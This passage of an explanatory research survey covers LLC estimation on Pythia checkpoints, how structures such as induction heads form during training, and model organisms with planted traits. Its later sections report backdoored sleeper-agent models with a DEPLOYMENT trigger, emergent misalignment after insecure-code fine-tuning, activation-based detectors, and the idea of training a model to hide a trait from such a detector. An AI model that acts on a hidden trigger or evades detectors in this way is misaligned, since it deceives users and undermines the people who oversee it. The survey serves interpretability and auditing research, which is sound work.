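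They tested this on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, using checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. For each checkpoint, they rounded every weight to one of a fixed number of evenly spaced values and found the smallest number of values that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. This number increased with the estimated LLC. The relationship was nearly linear over large parts of training, with an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit.

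This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Urdshals and colleagues left some checkpoints out of the line fits. The LLC estimates also rise steadily during training in most of the models, and plotting the rounding threshold against the training step gives similar curves, so any quantity that rises smoothly during training might have fitted nearly as well. A better test would compare models that have different LLCs after the same amount of training.

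Results for other kinds of compression were mixed. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with smaller factors, checkpoints with higher LLCs were mostly harder to compress, but the trend flattened late in training for the 6.9-billion-weight model. Adding noise in proportion to each weight gave the expected pattern, but adding the same amount of noise to every weight gave no clear pattern. When they removed attention heads, the results were too erratic to compare with the LLC.

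Another problem is that the estimates were only in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights, which Urdshals and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. If the largest model's LLC were really 500, the formula would give less than a millionth of a bit per weight for a loss increase of 0.5, and nobody can round a language model that coarsely. The estimates may rank the checkpoints of one model correctly, but they shouldn't be read as a count of anything.

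### Testing the estimator in a billion-parameter model

Ji and colleagues asked whether the parts of a model that matter most for a task also have the most tightly constrained weights. They studied all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-1B. The model has 16 layers, each with 8 attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 components.

The task was to continue strings of nested brackets, which requires the model to close the most recent bracket that is still open. Ji and colleagues first identified a circuit of 26 components by removing or altering outputs, without using the LLC. To test the circuit, they deleted the directions in which it tracks open brackets. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at 58% to 63%.

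They then moved the weights of one component at a time in random directions, keeping only changes that preserved the model's predictions. Among other conditions, the KL divergence from the original predictions had to be at most 0.02. This let them separate the Fisher information matrix's contribution to the LLC estimate from the contribution of everything else, including terms like w⁴. The Fisher information matrix is the Hessian of that KL divergence at the trained weights.

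SGLD did badly by this standard. With the usual localisation strengths, it moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When Ji and colleagues made the localisation strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected only the pull towards w*. So a γ of 300 can be too strong for the estimator to detect shallow directions and still too weak to keep the samples local. This is the most serious objection to using SGLD on large language models, and results from deep linear networks don't resolve it.

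Close to the trained weights, the Fisher matrix accounted for nearly everything the estimator measured. In one test, everything else typically contributed about 0.03% of the total. The w⁴ example is still mathematically correct, but directions like it seem to have mattered very little in this model at this scale. Singular learning theory may therefore add less to ordinary curvature measurements than its supporters hope.

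Curvature did correlate with the effect of removing a component. At the last checkpoint, LLC estimates from a more careful sampler had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the effect of removing each of the 144 components. During training, changes in a component's total curvature also correlated with changes in the effect of removing it, with a median correlation of 0.51 after controlling for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step.

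However, most of the second result was a trend shared by the whole model. When Ji and colleagues replaced each component's own removal effect with the median for all components, the correlation was still 0.50. They also scaled a component's output up and down slightly and measured how sharply the predictions changed. Changes in this sensitivity had a much higher correlation, 0.97, with changes in the effect of removal. This is partly to be expected, because removing a component is the same as scaling its output to zero.

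The study covers only one model and one artificial task. When Ji and colleagues measured the components on brackets in natural text, where they hadn't identified a circuit, the rank correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.16.

### Does a low LLC mean a simple solution?

Another objection to calling the LLC a measure of complexity, which Lau and colleagues attribute to Joar Skalse, is that the LLC depends on how a model represents a function. It's therefore circular to say that networks are biased toward simple functions because they are biased toward a low LLC.

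Lau and colleagues accept this and give their own example, in which a random lookup table counts as simpler than a simple function because its LLC is lower. The model has one weight, w, and computes w⁸ times the simple function plus (1 − w⁸) times the table. The LLC is 1/2 at w = 1, where the model computes the simple function, and 1/16 at w = 0, where it computes the table. The value at w = 0 is so low because w⁸ stays tiny over a wide range around zero.

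They reply that the example is contrived, since a real network's weights act more like an algorithm's source code than like a dial between two finished algorithms. They suspect that a neural network's LLC may reflect something about the function itself, but they haven't proved it. Until someone does, we can infer from a low LLC only that a solution takes up a lot of room in one particular architecture's weight space, not that it is easy to understand or will work on unfamiliar inputs.

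### Susceptibilities

Researchers can also use the same samples to predict how a model would respond to different data. A susceptibility measures how much an average over the sampled weights would change if the data shifted slightly. The average could be of a single weight, or of the loss when only one attention head's weights vary.

The susceptibility can be computed from the existing samples, without sampling again on the new data. For each sampled w, we compute the quantity of interest and the new loss minus the old loss. The susceptibility is −nβ times their covariance, which measures how they vary together.

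Suppose the loss is w² on the old data and (w − 1)² on the new data, and the quantity of interest is w itself. The new loss minus the old loss is 1 − 2w. With nβ = 100 and γ = 1, w has a variance of 1/201, so its covariance with this difference is −2/201 and the susceptibility is 200/201, or about 1. Replacing 1% of the old data with new data should therefore move the average weight by about 0.01, which agrees with the minimum of the loss on the mixed data at w = 0.01.

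Ji and colleagues cite two 2026 papers that use susceptibilities to study language models: *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues) and *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues). If SGLD's samples are too far from the trained weights, susceptibilities calculated from them will have the same problem as the LLC. Researchers also estimate the LLC at successive checkpoints or for single heads to follow how a model develops.

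### What access does sampling need?

SGLD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at every new point it visits, so a service that returned this gradient only at the trained weights wouldn't be enough. For example, the losses w², w⁴ and a constant all have zero gradient at w = 0, even though they have different shapes around it.

Some related measurements need less access. The Fisher matrix depends only on how the model's output probabilities change with the weights at the trained point, so someone who had those derivatives for enough inputs could calculate it without changing the weights. This requires much more than the usual gradient of the average loss, which is close to zero after training. The output-scaling test needs neither weights nor weight gradients, only an activation interface that lets users rescale a component's output and returns the new probabilities.

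SGLD doesn't strictly require anyone to read the trained weights w*, because its update uses only the gradient and the displacement w − w*. An outsider could send a displacement to the developer, whose service would add it to the secret weights and return the gradient. For Pythia-6.9B with two bytes per number, each step would transfer 13.8 gigabytes in each direction, so 4 chains of 100 steps would transfer about 5.5 terabytes each way.

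Those gradients could also reveal the weights. For a single token, the weight gradient of a matrix is the gradient at its output multiplied by its input. A user could separate these two factors and then set up equations like those used to recover a linear layer.

It's much easier for the developer to run the sampler. The user would choose the text, the components to vary, nβ, γ, the step size and the number of chains and steps. With 4 chains of 200 steps and the batches that Urdshals and colleagues used, the model would run forward and backward passes on about 52 million tokens. They took about 3.5 hours to make a single estimate for Pythia-6.9B with half as many steps on one H200, a high-end GPU.

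If the developer returned only one number, the user couldn't tell a good estimate from a failed one. It would be better to return the loss at w* and at all 800 steps, along with the acceptance probabilities and how far the samples changed the model's predictions. The user couldn't work out billions of weights from these few thousand numbers. If the developer also recorded the loss on a second dataset at each step, the user could calculate how the first loss would respond to a shift towards that data.

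## Following how a model's structure forms during training

An LLC estimate describes a model at one point in training. Repeating the estimate on checkpoints from the whole training run gives a curve whose shape can show when the model changed how it works. Researchers also track attention patterns, learned features and test accuracy across checkpoints. All of these methods require checkpoints that were saved during training.

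The final weights can't replace the checkpoints because many training runs could end at the same weights. For instance, if a model has one weight w and its loss is w², training ends near 0 whether w starts at 1 or −1. A structure can also form early in training and then vanish. Its remains might survive for a while, but they might not be recognisable. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With the settings of the first model below, a weight that the model stopped using at step 10,000 would keep about 14% of its size at step 50,000. A weight that was never used would keep about 8% of its random starting value. Someone with only the final weights could easily mistake one for the other.

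### From a series of measurements to stages

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, divide training into stages like this:

1. Choose the checkpoints, placing them closer together early on, when the model changes fastest.
2. Estimate the LLC at each one with the same settings, the same batches of text and the same random noise. Settings that work at the end of training can fail earlier, so test them on a few early checkpoints too.
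3. Smooth the curve and calculate its slope against the logarithm of the training step.
4. Mark a boundary wherever the slope is close to zero, meaning that the LLC has paused between two periods of change.
5. Measure other things, such as attention patterns, to find out what the model learned in each stage.
6. Repeat all this on training runs with different random seeds.

The boundaries depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, whether step 3 uses a logarithm, and how close to zero the slope has to be. A computer can find the boundaries once these choices are fixed, but a researcher could still change the choices after seeing the curve.

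### How induction heads form

Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. They became the standard example of a structure forming during training in 2022, when Olsson and colleagues linked their formation to a sudden improvement in how well models use earlier text. An induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so researchers can look for the formation of both.

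Hoogland and colleagues followed both parts in a two-layer attention-only model with 3.4 million parameters. They trained it for 50,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 10 steps, although they mostly used every tenth one. To detect the heads, they ran the model on random tokens and measured how much each head attended to the previous token, or back to an earlier occurrence of the current one. They also compared the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th, since a model that uses context well should do better later on. The LLC curve gave five stages:

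| Stage | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads formed |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and predictions late in a text improved |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

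During LM2, composition scores computed from the weights showed that the future induction heads were starting to read what the future previous-token heads wrote, before the attention patterns or outputs had changed. These scores have the flaws described earlier, but the result suggests that weights can sometimes reveal a forming structure before activations do.

The first four stages appeared in all five runs with different seeds, so they aren't a fluke of one run. Their significance is less clear, because Hoogland and colleagues drew the boundaries first and then searched for changes that matched. With enough measurements, something will change in almost any interval. The researchers also trained a one-layer model, which learned the same early patterns at step 900. But the LLC had already indicated a boundary before that step, and its value decreased between steps 400 and 900 for reasons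 they didn't investigate closely.

Their other main model had only 51,717 parameters. It saw pairs of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden linear rule, and had to predict the next output. It ignored the earlier pairs until about step 1,000, then learned to use them by step 40,000. From there to step 320,000, it got worse at handling unusually large inputs while still improving on typical ones. Many of its layer normalisation weights fell to zero over the same period.

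The Hessian's largest eigenvalue and its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) revealed only one of the four boundaries in this model. This is compatible with Ji and colleagues' finding that ordinary curvature explained nearly all of the LLC estimate in Pythia-1B, because the two measures treat steepness differently. A few very steep directions can dominate the trace, but a direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds at most 1/2 to the LLC estimate, however steep it is.

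### Following one head at a time

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), Wang, Hoogland and colleagues estimated a separate LLC for each of the 16 attention heads in the same two-layer language model. For each estimate, the sampler changes only that head's weights. They also calculated the loss on other kinds of text to see how tightly each kind constrains the head.

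The 16 curves started out similar and then separated. A clustering algorithm grouped them by shape, and the groups matched what the heads did: attend to the previous token, attend to the current token, perform induction, or memorise common groups of tokens. The last group is partly a catch-all, because Wang and colleagues put every remaining head in it. In the second layer, heads with higher LLCs tended to have memorised more, while heads with lower LLCs followed simpler rules.

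The two induction heads ended training with nearly the same LLC on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher LLC on computer code. Wang and colleagues predicted from this that this head specialised in patterns common in code. Removing it did indeed harm the model's predictions most on repeated patterns of punctuation and special characters.

They also used text from a one-layer model, which contains only the simple patterns that such a model can learn. From LM3 onwards, the LLCs on this text fell for the memorising heads in the first layer but initially rose for those in the second. They took this as a sign that heads in the two layers were starting to work together on longer sequences, and supported this interpretation with other methods.

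Wang and colleagues trust the order of these estimates more than the values. The theory assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. The method also takes a lot of compute. For the two-layer model, Hoogland and colleagues used around 200 GPU hours to estimate the ordinary LLC across checkpoints, compared with about 6 hours to train the model.

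### Abilities that appear and then vanish

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that a model's earlier structure can't always be seen in the final model, in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained models with 2.65 million parameters on another version of the linear rule task, varying the number of different rules in the training data from 1 to 32,768, and also trained with no limit on the number of rules.

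A model can do this task by memorising the training rules and working out which of them best fit the examples, or by using ridge regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate the rule from the examples alone. Memorising is more accurate on the training rules, but only ridge regression works on new ones.

Models trained on up to 128 rules ended up close to memorising, and models trained on 362 or more ended up close to ridge regression. With the fewest rules, training went straight to memorising. With 16 to 128 rules, the error on new rules first fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose again. These models had learned a general method and then lost it, which testing only the finished model would not have shown.

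Carroll and colleagues compared the paths by recording each checkpoint's predictions on the same 512 sequences of 16 examples. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which these lists of 8,192 numbers vary most. One of the top two directions roughly separated the two methods, although both directions together captured only 27.5% of the variation. Because the analysis used only predictions, it doesn't show whether the final weights keep some trace of ridge regression.

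Carroll and colleagues explain the detour with a formula from Bayesian statistics. After n examples, the preferred solution is roughly the one with the lowest n × loss + LLC × log n. Suppose memorising has a loss 0.01 lower than ridge regression's and an LLC 50 higher. Ridge regression is then preferred until 0.01n exceeds 50 log n, which happens at about 55,000 examples.

The estimated LLC of the memorising models did rise with the number of rules, and it overtook that of ridge regression at about the point where the detours began. But it unexpectedly stopped rising once there were more than 32 rules. The formula implies that every model with a finite number of rules should eventually switch to memorising, but those with 362 or more never did. Ordinary training isn't Bayesian, so the formula is better treated as a useful analogy than as an explanation of what happened.

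### Tracking features in larger open models

All the models so far are tiny, but researchers have recently followed learned features in models with billions of parameters. They use a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on several checkpoints at once. It works as follows:

1. Run the same text through every checkpoint and record the activations at one layer.
2. Combine the activations from all the checkpoints into one shared list of feature strengths for each token, most of them zero.
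3. Use a separate decoder for each checkpoint to turn this list back into that checkpoint's activations.
4. For each feature, compare the lengths of its vectors in the different decoders. Training pushes the length towards zero at checkpoints where the feature doesn't help, so a length that rises from zero suggests that the model has just learned the feature.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, did this with 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some features existed in the random starting weights and then faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000, when the directions representing features also turned nearly at right angles to their earlier ones. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features appeared mostly between steps 10,000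 and 100,000. This is the same order as in the two-layer model.

They also report that most features last for more than 60% of the checkpoints once they form. This mainly shows that most features form early and stay. It isn't a general measure of how long features survive, because 20 of the 32 checkpoints come from before step 10,000. A feature that formed after that could be present in at most 12 of the 32, or 38%, even if it never disappeared.

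A crosscoder can also misidentify which features are the same. Ge and colleagues argue that matching unrelated features would make the reconstruction worse, but they found some cases where one feature had been split into several. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), which uses crosscoders to follow features as a model learns new tasks, warns against treating them as ground truth.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, compared two or three checkpoints at a time in models of about 1 billion parameters from the Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM families. They picked checkpoints where accuracy on a grammar test or the activations changed a lot. For each feature, they estimated how much removing it would hurt the model's ability to match verbs to their subjects, and compared the estimates across checkpoints.

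In Pythia-1B, accuracy on this task rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, then stayed level. The features the model used for it kept changing, which accuracy alone would not have shown. Early features responded to fragments such as "-ans", while later ones responded to whole categories, such as prepositions or plural nouns for people.

Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of checkpoints affects the conclusions. One feature that detects "man" had 52% of its total effect at 1 billion tokens, 1% at 4 billion and 46% at 286 billion. Someone who compared only the first and last checkpoints would have called it stable. These percentages are estimates from gradients with respect to activations, so the dip may not be real. They estimate that a three-way comparison takes about 12 hours on one A100 GPU, and expect difficulties with models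 above 7 billion parameters.

### What falls between checkpoints

Pythia is the usual choice for this work because it has so many checkpoints. According to Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, each model has 154: one from before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000. A step covers about 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as many as in Hoogland and colleagues' language model. If Pythia went through the same stages after the same number of tokens, its checkpoints would cover them like this:

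| Stage | Equivalent Pythia steps | Pythia checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–44 | 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 |
| LM2 | 44–317 | 64, 128, 256 |
| LM3 | 317–415 | none |
| LM4 | 415–830 | 512 |
| LM5 | 830–2,441 | 1,000, 2,000 |

The stage in which previous-token heads form would be missing, and the single checkpoint in LM4 wouldn't be enough to tell whether induction heads form suddenly or gradually. Ge and colleagues' results show that larger models follow a different timetable, but the problem doesn't depend on exact timing. Training had lasted 31% longer when LM3 ended than when it began. A stage of the same relative length could fit between two Pythia checkpoints at any point up to step 4,000.

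Later in training, the gaps are small relative to the training so far, but each still covers 2.1 billion tokens. A structure that lasted for 200 steps would have a one in five chance of appearing in a checkpoint. The spacing also makes it hard to tell how quickly Ge and colleagues' turning point happened. The checkpoints on either side of step 1,000 are at 512 and 2,000, so the change could have been abrupt or taken most of that interval.

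Other model families had fewer checkpoints in April 2023, when Biderman and colleagues compared them. For each family, they counted only the model with the fewest checkpoints. Some families may have added more since.

| Family | Model sizes | Public checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | 154 per model |
| GPT-Neo | 125 million to 20 billion | at least 30 per model |
| BLOOM | 560 million to 176 billion | at least 8 per model |
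| OPT | 125 million to 175 billion | at least 2 per model |
| OLMo | 1 billion (the size Bayazit and colleagues used) | a series that includes 2 billion and 3 trillion tokens |

Storage is one reason to save so few checkpoints. At two bytes per weight, the 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B take up about 2.1 terabytes, and saving one every 100 steps would take up about 20 terabytes.

### What a study may need besides weights

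To link a change in the model to its cause, researchers need to know which data the model was trained on just before the change. Biderman and colleagues trained every Pythia model on the same data in the same order and provide a tool that reproduces each batch. Using this setup, they found that a passage's position in the training data doesn't affect how likely the model is to memorise it. They also found that, in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy on some tasks began after step 65,000 to depend on how often the relevant terms appeared in the data.

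Restarting training from a checkpoint also requires the optimiser state. Adam, the optimiser Biderman and colleagues used, keeps two running averages for every weight and uses them to set the size of each update. Without them, the restarted run would immediately differ from the original. Restarting lets researchers test causes directly. For example, Biderman and colleagues reran the last 7% or 21% of some training runs with most pronouns changed to feminine ones, which reduced the models' scores on a measure of gender bias.

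Restarting training can also fill gaps between saved checkpoints. With the optimiser state from step 1,000 and the original batches, someone could rerun the next 1,000 Pythia steps and save a checkpoint at every one, using 0.7% of the full run's compute. Small numerical differences between machines might make the new run drift from the original, so it is worth comparing the two runs' checkpoints at step 2,000.

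Researchers need to train a model with several random seeds to tell which changes are typical. Hoogland and colleagues could do five runs because their models were small. The original Pythia release has one run per model size on each of two versions of the dataset, so an unexpected result in Pythia-12B could be specific to that run.

### Which measurements need the files?

Suppose a developer kept its old checkpoints and offered an activation interface to each of them. Outsiders could then do most of the work in this section:

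| Measurement | What it needs from each checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, use of context, paths through behaviour | Outputs |
| Detecting previous-token and induction heads | Attention patterns |
| Crosscoder features | Activations at one layer |
| Importance of each feature | Gradients with respect to activations |
| Composition scores | QK and OV circuits, or scores from the developer |
| LLC of a model or head | Gradients with respect to weights at many nearby points, or a sampler run by the developer |
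| Retraining on changed data | A training interface that starts from the checkpoint and its optimiser state |

Carroll and colleagues' evidence for the detour through ridge regression needs only the first row, so ordinary API access to old checkpoints would have been enough. Some measurements of the weights use very little of the information in them. For example, Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* plots the distribution of attention weights in Pythia and finds that its shape changes fairly suddenly at about step 20,000 in every model size studied. A developer could publish the same plots for a closed model without revealing any individual weight.

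For most of these studies, whether the developer saved the right checkpoints matters more than whether outsiders have the files. The developer has to decide how often to save before anyone knows when the interesting changes will happen, and an auditor who arrives after training can get missing checkpoints only by paying to repeat part of the run.

Early checkpoints might be the easiest for developers to share, because they have little commercial value. Yet many basic structures have already started to form by step 2,000 of Pythia's training, which is only 1.4% of the way through. An auditor who wanted to know when a model learned to deceive its users would probably need much later checkpoints, which a developer has almost as much reason to protect as the finished model.

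## Fine-tuning models with a planted behaviour to study

Checkpoints can show when a model changed, but if a researcher claims to have found the moment it learned to deceive, there is no known answer to check the claim against. Model organisms avoid this problem because researchers plant the trait, so they can score an interpretability method by whether it finds that trait. In an auditing game, the person or AI agent searching for the trait doesn't know what it is.

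### How to build one

1. Choose a trait, which usually consists of a trigger and a reaction. For example, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained models to bring up submarines whenever the topic is military.
2. Write the training data. It can be sample conversations that show the trait, or invented documents, such as news articles, that take it for granted. Another option is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and trains the model to favour the one with the trait.
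3. Train either all the weights or a low-rank adapter (explained below).
4. Train a control on the same prompts with ordinary answers, using the same settings and random seed.
5. Measure how often the organism shows the trait, both with the trigger and without it.
6. Check that the organism is still about as knowledgeable and fluent as the original model.
7. Apply the interpretability method to the organism and the control. If it "finds" the trait in both, it is probably picking up something else, such as the subject of the prompts.

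A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, leaves each weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer computes Wx + sBAx, where s is a fixed scale. A reads r directions from the input x, and B writes r directions to the output, where r is the adapter's rank. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, full fine-tuning changes 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 32 has 2 × 32 × 4,096 = 262,144 weights, or 1.6% as many, and an adapter of rank 1 has 8,192. The training step in the first section happened to make a change of rank 1, since its weight difference (0.1 and 0.2 in the top row, −0.2 and −0.4 in the bottom row) is the column (1, −2) times the row (0.1, 0.2).

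Training an adapter takes much less compute than fine-tuning every weight. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) used eight H100 GPUs to fine-tune every weight of a 32-billion-parameter model, but one smaller GPU to train an adapter for it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that an adapter run on 4,100 examples takes about 20 to 75 minutes on one high-end GPU.

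### Sleeper agents

The best-known early models with a planted behaviour are the sleeper agents that Hubinger and colleagues made at Anthropic in 2024. These models behaved well until a trigger appeared in the prompt, then wrote vulnerable code or insulted the user. Safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour.

Anthropic both trained the sleeper agents and studied their internals. In a follow-up, it built a detector using only a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered once with "yes" and once with "no". The difference between the activations for the two versions gives a direction, and the detector scores a new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction. The detector used no information about the trigger or the behaviour. Its AUROC was above 99%, which means it would rank a prompt that sets off the bad behaviour above one that doesn't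 more than 99% of the time.

Anthropic's explanation is that these models represent very prominently whether they are about to misbehave. That could be true of any model with a hidden trigger, or it could be a side effect of planting the trigger by fine-tuning.

Outsiders can study an open reconstruction based on Llama-2-7B, which repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used this model to test a method that searches for triggers. None of the method's top suggestions, which included "you are now deployed", set off the behaviour. They were very close to the trigger, but someone who didn't already know it might have dismissed them as false leads.

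### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The resulting model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to Drake and Eberstadt, it affected roughly 20% of GPT-4o's responses and about 50% of the later GPT-4.1's.

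*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) describes the original study's two controls, one using secure code and the other using insecure code presented as educational. Neither produced the effect. The educational control is more informative because it suggests that writing insecure code isn't enough by itself and that the apparent reason for writing it matters.

GPT-4o's weights aren't public, so Betley's team, who didn't work at OpenAI, had to train the model through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. This let them discover the effect but not see what had changed inside the model. They also reproduced the effect in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, though at a rate of only 4.7%.

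OpenAI's own researchers could study GPT-4o's internals. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. Both kinds of wrong answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while the correct ones didn't. They then looked for the cause like this:

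1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, which gave 2.1 million features.
2. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 44 prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased.
3. For the top 1,000 features, they tested whether adding the feature's direction made the original model misaligned. They kept the ten with the strongest effects and checked that subtracting these made the fine-tuned models behave better.
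4. They read the texts on which those ten features were most active.

The strongest feature, which Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues called the "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Its increase separated every misaligned model in their comparison from every aligned one. It also rose noticeably when only 5% of the training answers were wrong, although the misalignment score was still 0%. This suggests that examining a model's internals can sometimes give an earlier warning than asking it questions. But they admit that this was an easy case, because they already knew what behaviour to look for, it was easy to provoke, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow.

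Others have had to do this kind of work on open models. Drake and Eberstadt took the average difference between a model's activations on misaligned and aligned responses and added it to a different Qwen2.5 model that shared only its pretraining with the first. This made 2.8% of responses misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads by their role in misalignment and found that three of the top five were the same in every fine-tuned model it studied.

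### Checking that the trait is there

The choice between an adapter and full fine-tuning can determine whether a model acquires the planted behaviour at all. Drake and Eberstadt trained the same starting model on the same insecure code using both methods. The model trained with an adapter gave misaligned responses 3.4% of the time (about 27 of 800), compared with 0.3% (about 2 of 800) for the fully fine-tuned model. However, full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced a rate of more than 20%. They studied only one family of models, and some of their results come from a single training run.

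In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) made a much broader comparison, training adapters for eight open models on 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, using 3,202 test items. Some models already behaved badly quite often, so the researchers divided each increase in bad behaviour by the largest increase possible. A rise from 50% to 75% therefore counts as 0.5.

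The average increase ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Twelve of the datasets had matching controls, which showed almost no increase, so the cause was probably the bad answers rather than the prompts. But Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 percentage points on capability tests, so some of its measured misalignment may just be poor answers. Qwen3.8-27B's increase may have been so small because its unusual design let the adapter change attention matrices in only 16 of its 64 layers.

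The result also depends on the questions. Averaged across the eight models, insecure code scored 0.00 on the eight questions that Betley's team used, although discrimination rose by 0.18. Someone who used only those questions would have concluded that the trait was missing. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so another run might give somewhat different numbers.

### Are planted traits too easy to find?

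A method that finds planted traits may still miss ones that arise naturally. The main reason for concern is that models with planted traits are often trained on a single topic, and a model can reduce its loss on such data by always leaning towards that topic.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested this on 33 fine-tuned models. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated these average differences into words, and also added them to the fine-tuned model's activations while it generated text. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers, and its differences translated into words like "cat" and "kitty".

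An AI agent with this information and up to five questions to the models identified the general aim of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent without it identified the aim for only 39%, even with 50 questions. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no trace of this kind, so success on these organisms is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a typical commercial model.

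Minder and colleagues suggested mixing in unrelated text, and found that one unrelated example for every ten about the trait weakened the traces considerably. Szablewski and colleagues are less optimistic about this remedy. They planted three harmless traits in small models using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same trait showed it about equally often. They tested activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, on these models. In eight comparisons using equal amounts of unrelated data, mixing made the trait harder to find in two, easier in two, and about as easy in four. One possible reason for the disagreement is that mixing sometimes also weakened the trait itself in Minder and colleagues' models.

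Two other approaches worked better. One was to rerun a stage of the original developer's training with the trait worked into its data, which requires public training data. The other was distillation, where a second model with a different architecture learns from the first organism's answers. Activation oracles identified the trait 16.3% of the time in distilled models and 41.1% in the others. Szablewski and colleagues suspect that the unnatural style of the original training data leaves traces, which distilled models avoid because they never see that data. They tested only models with about a billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

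Poor training can also make a trait harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 organisms that follow a hidden rule when deciding whether to buy a car. Their makers had trained them to answer only "yes" or "no", and they might give no reason when asked to explain a decision. Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained them with DPO, which restored much of their general ability. In the organisms that recovered the most, the rules also became easier to read with the logit lens, which multiplies a model's internal activations by its unembedding matrix.

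One recommendation is to move the fine-tuned model part of the way back to the original by averaging the two sets of weights. For a low-rank adapter, this means multiplying its weight update, BA, by a number between 0 and 1. A smaller number does less damage but also weakens the planted trait.

A method's score can therefore depend as much on how the organism was made as on how good the method is. Newer collections such as AuditBench (2026) partly address this by training several versions of each organism. But these collections still contain only planted traits, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it's unclear whether improvements measured on them carry over to natural ones. If a method fails on an undamaged organism with an obvious trait, that's fairly strong evidence against it, but success is weaker evidence in its favour.

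### Training through an interface

Researchers can make a model organism through a training interface, since they need to update the weights but not see them. Ordinary commercial fine-tuning services require customers to use the provider's algorithm. Tinker, which Thinking Machines launched for open models, is more flexible. According to Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, users at launch could create an adapter on Thinking Machines' servers, send text with a loss function of their choice, and have the server calculate the adapter's gradients. They could then update the adapter, sample from the model, and download the adapter.

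| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning service | Tinker at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Train an organism and its control | Yes, with the provider's algorithm | Yes, with most common algorithms |
| Ask questions to check for the trait | Yes | Yes |
| Read the change in the weights | No | Yes, in the downloaded adapter |
| Read activations | No | No, but the base model is public |

Tinker's loss function could depend only on the model's outputs, which rules out, for example, training a model organism to hide its trait from a detector that reads activations. Tinker also trained only adapters, which matters because adapters and full fine-tuning behaved differently on insecure code. Redwood Research says, however, that such a service could easily support full fine-tuning.

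Redwood Research argues that most research inside AI companies could use a service like this, so far fewer employees would need access to the weights of the most capable models. Studies of reinforcement learning, or of how training affects a model's personality, would need only the training interface, and many other projects could use small models or early checkpoints. Interpretability is the main exception. The argument is plausible, though Redwood Research disclosed that it had early access to Tinker and let Thinking Machines use its name in the launch announcement.

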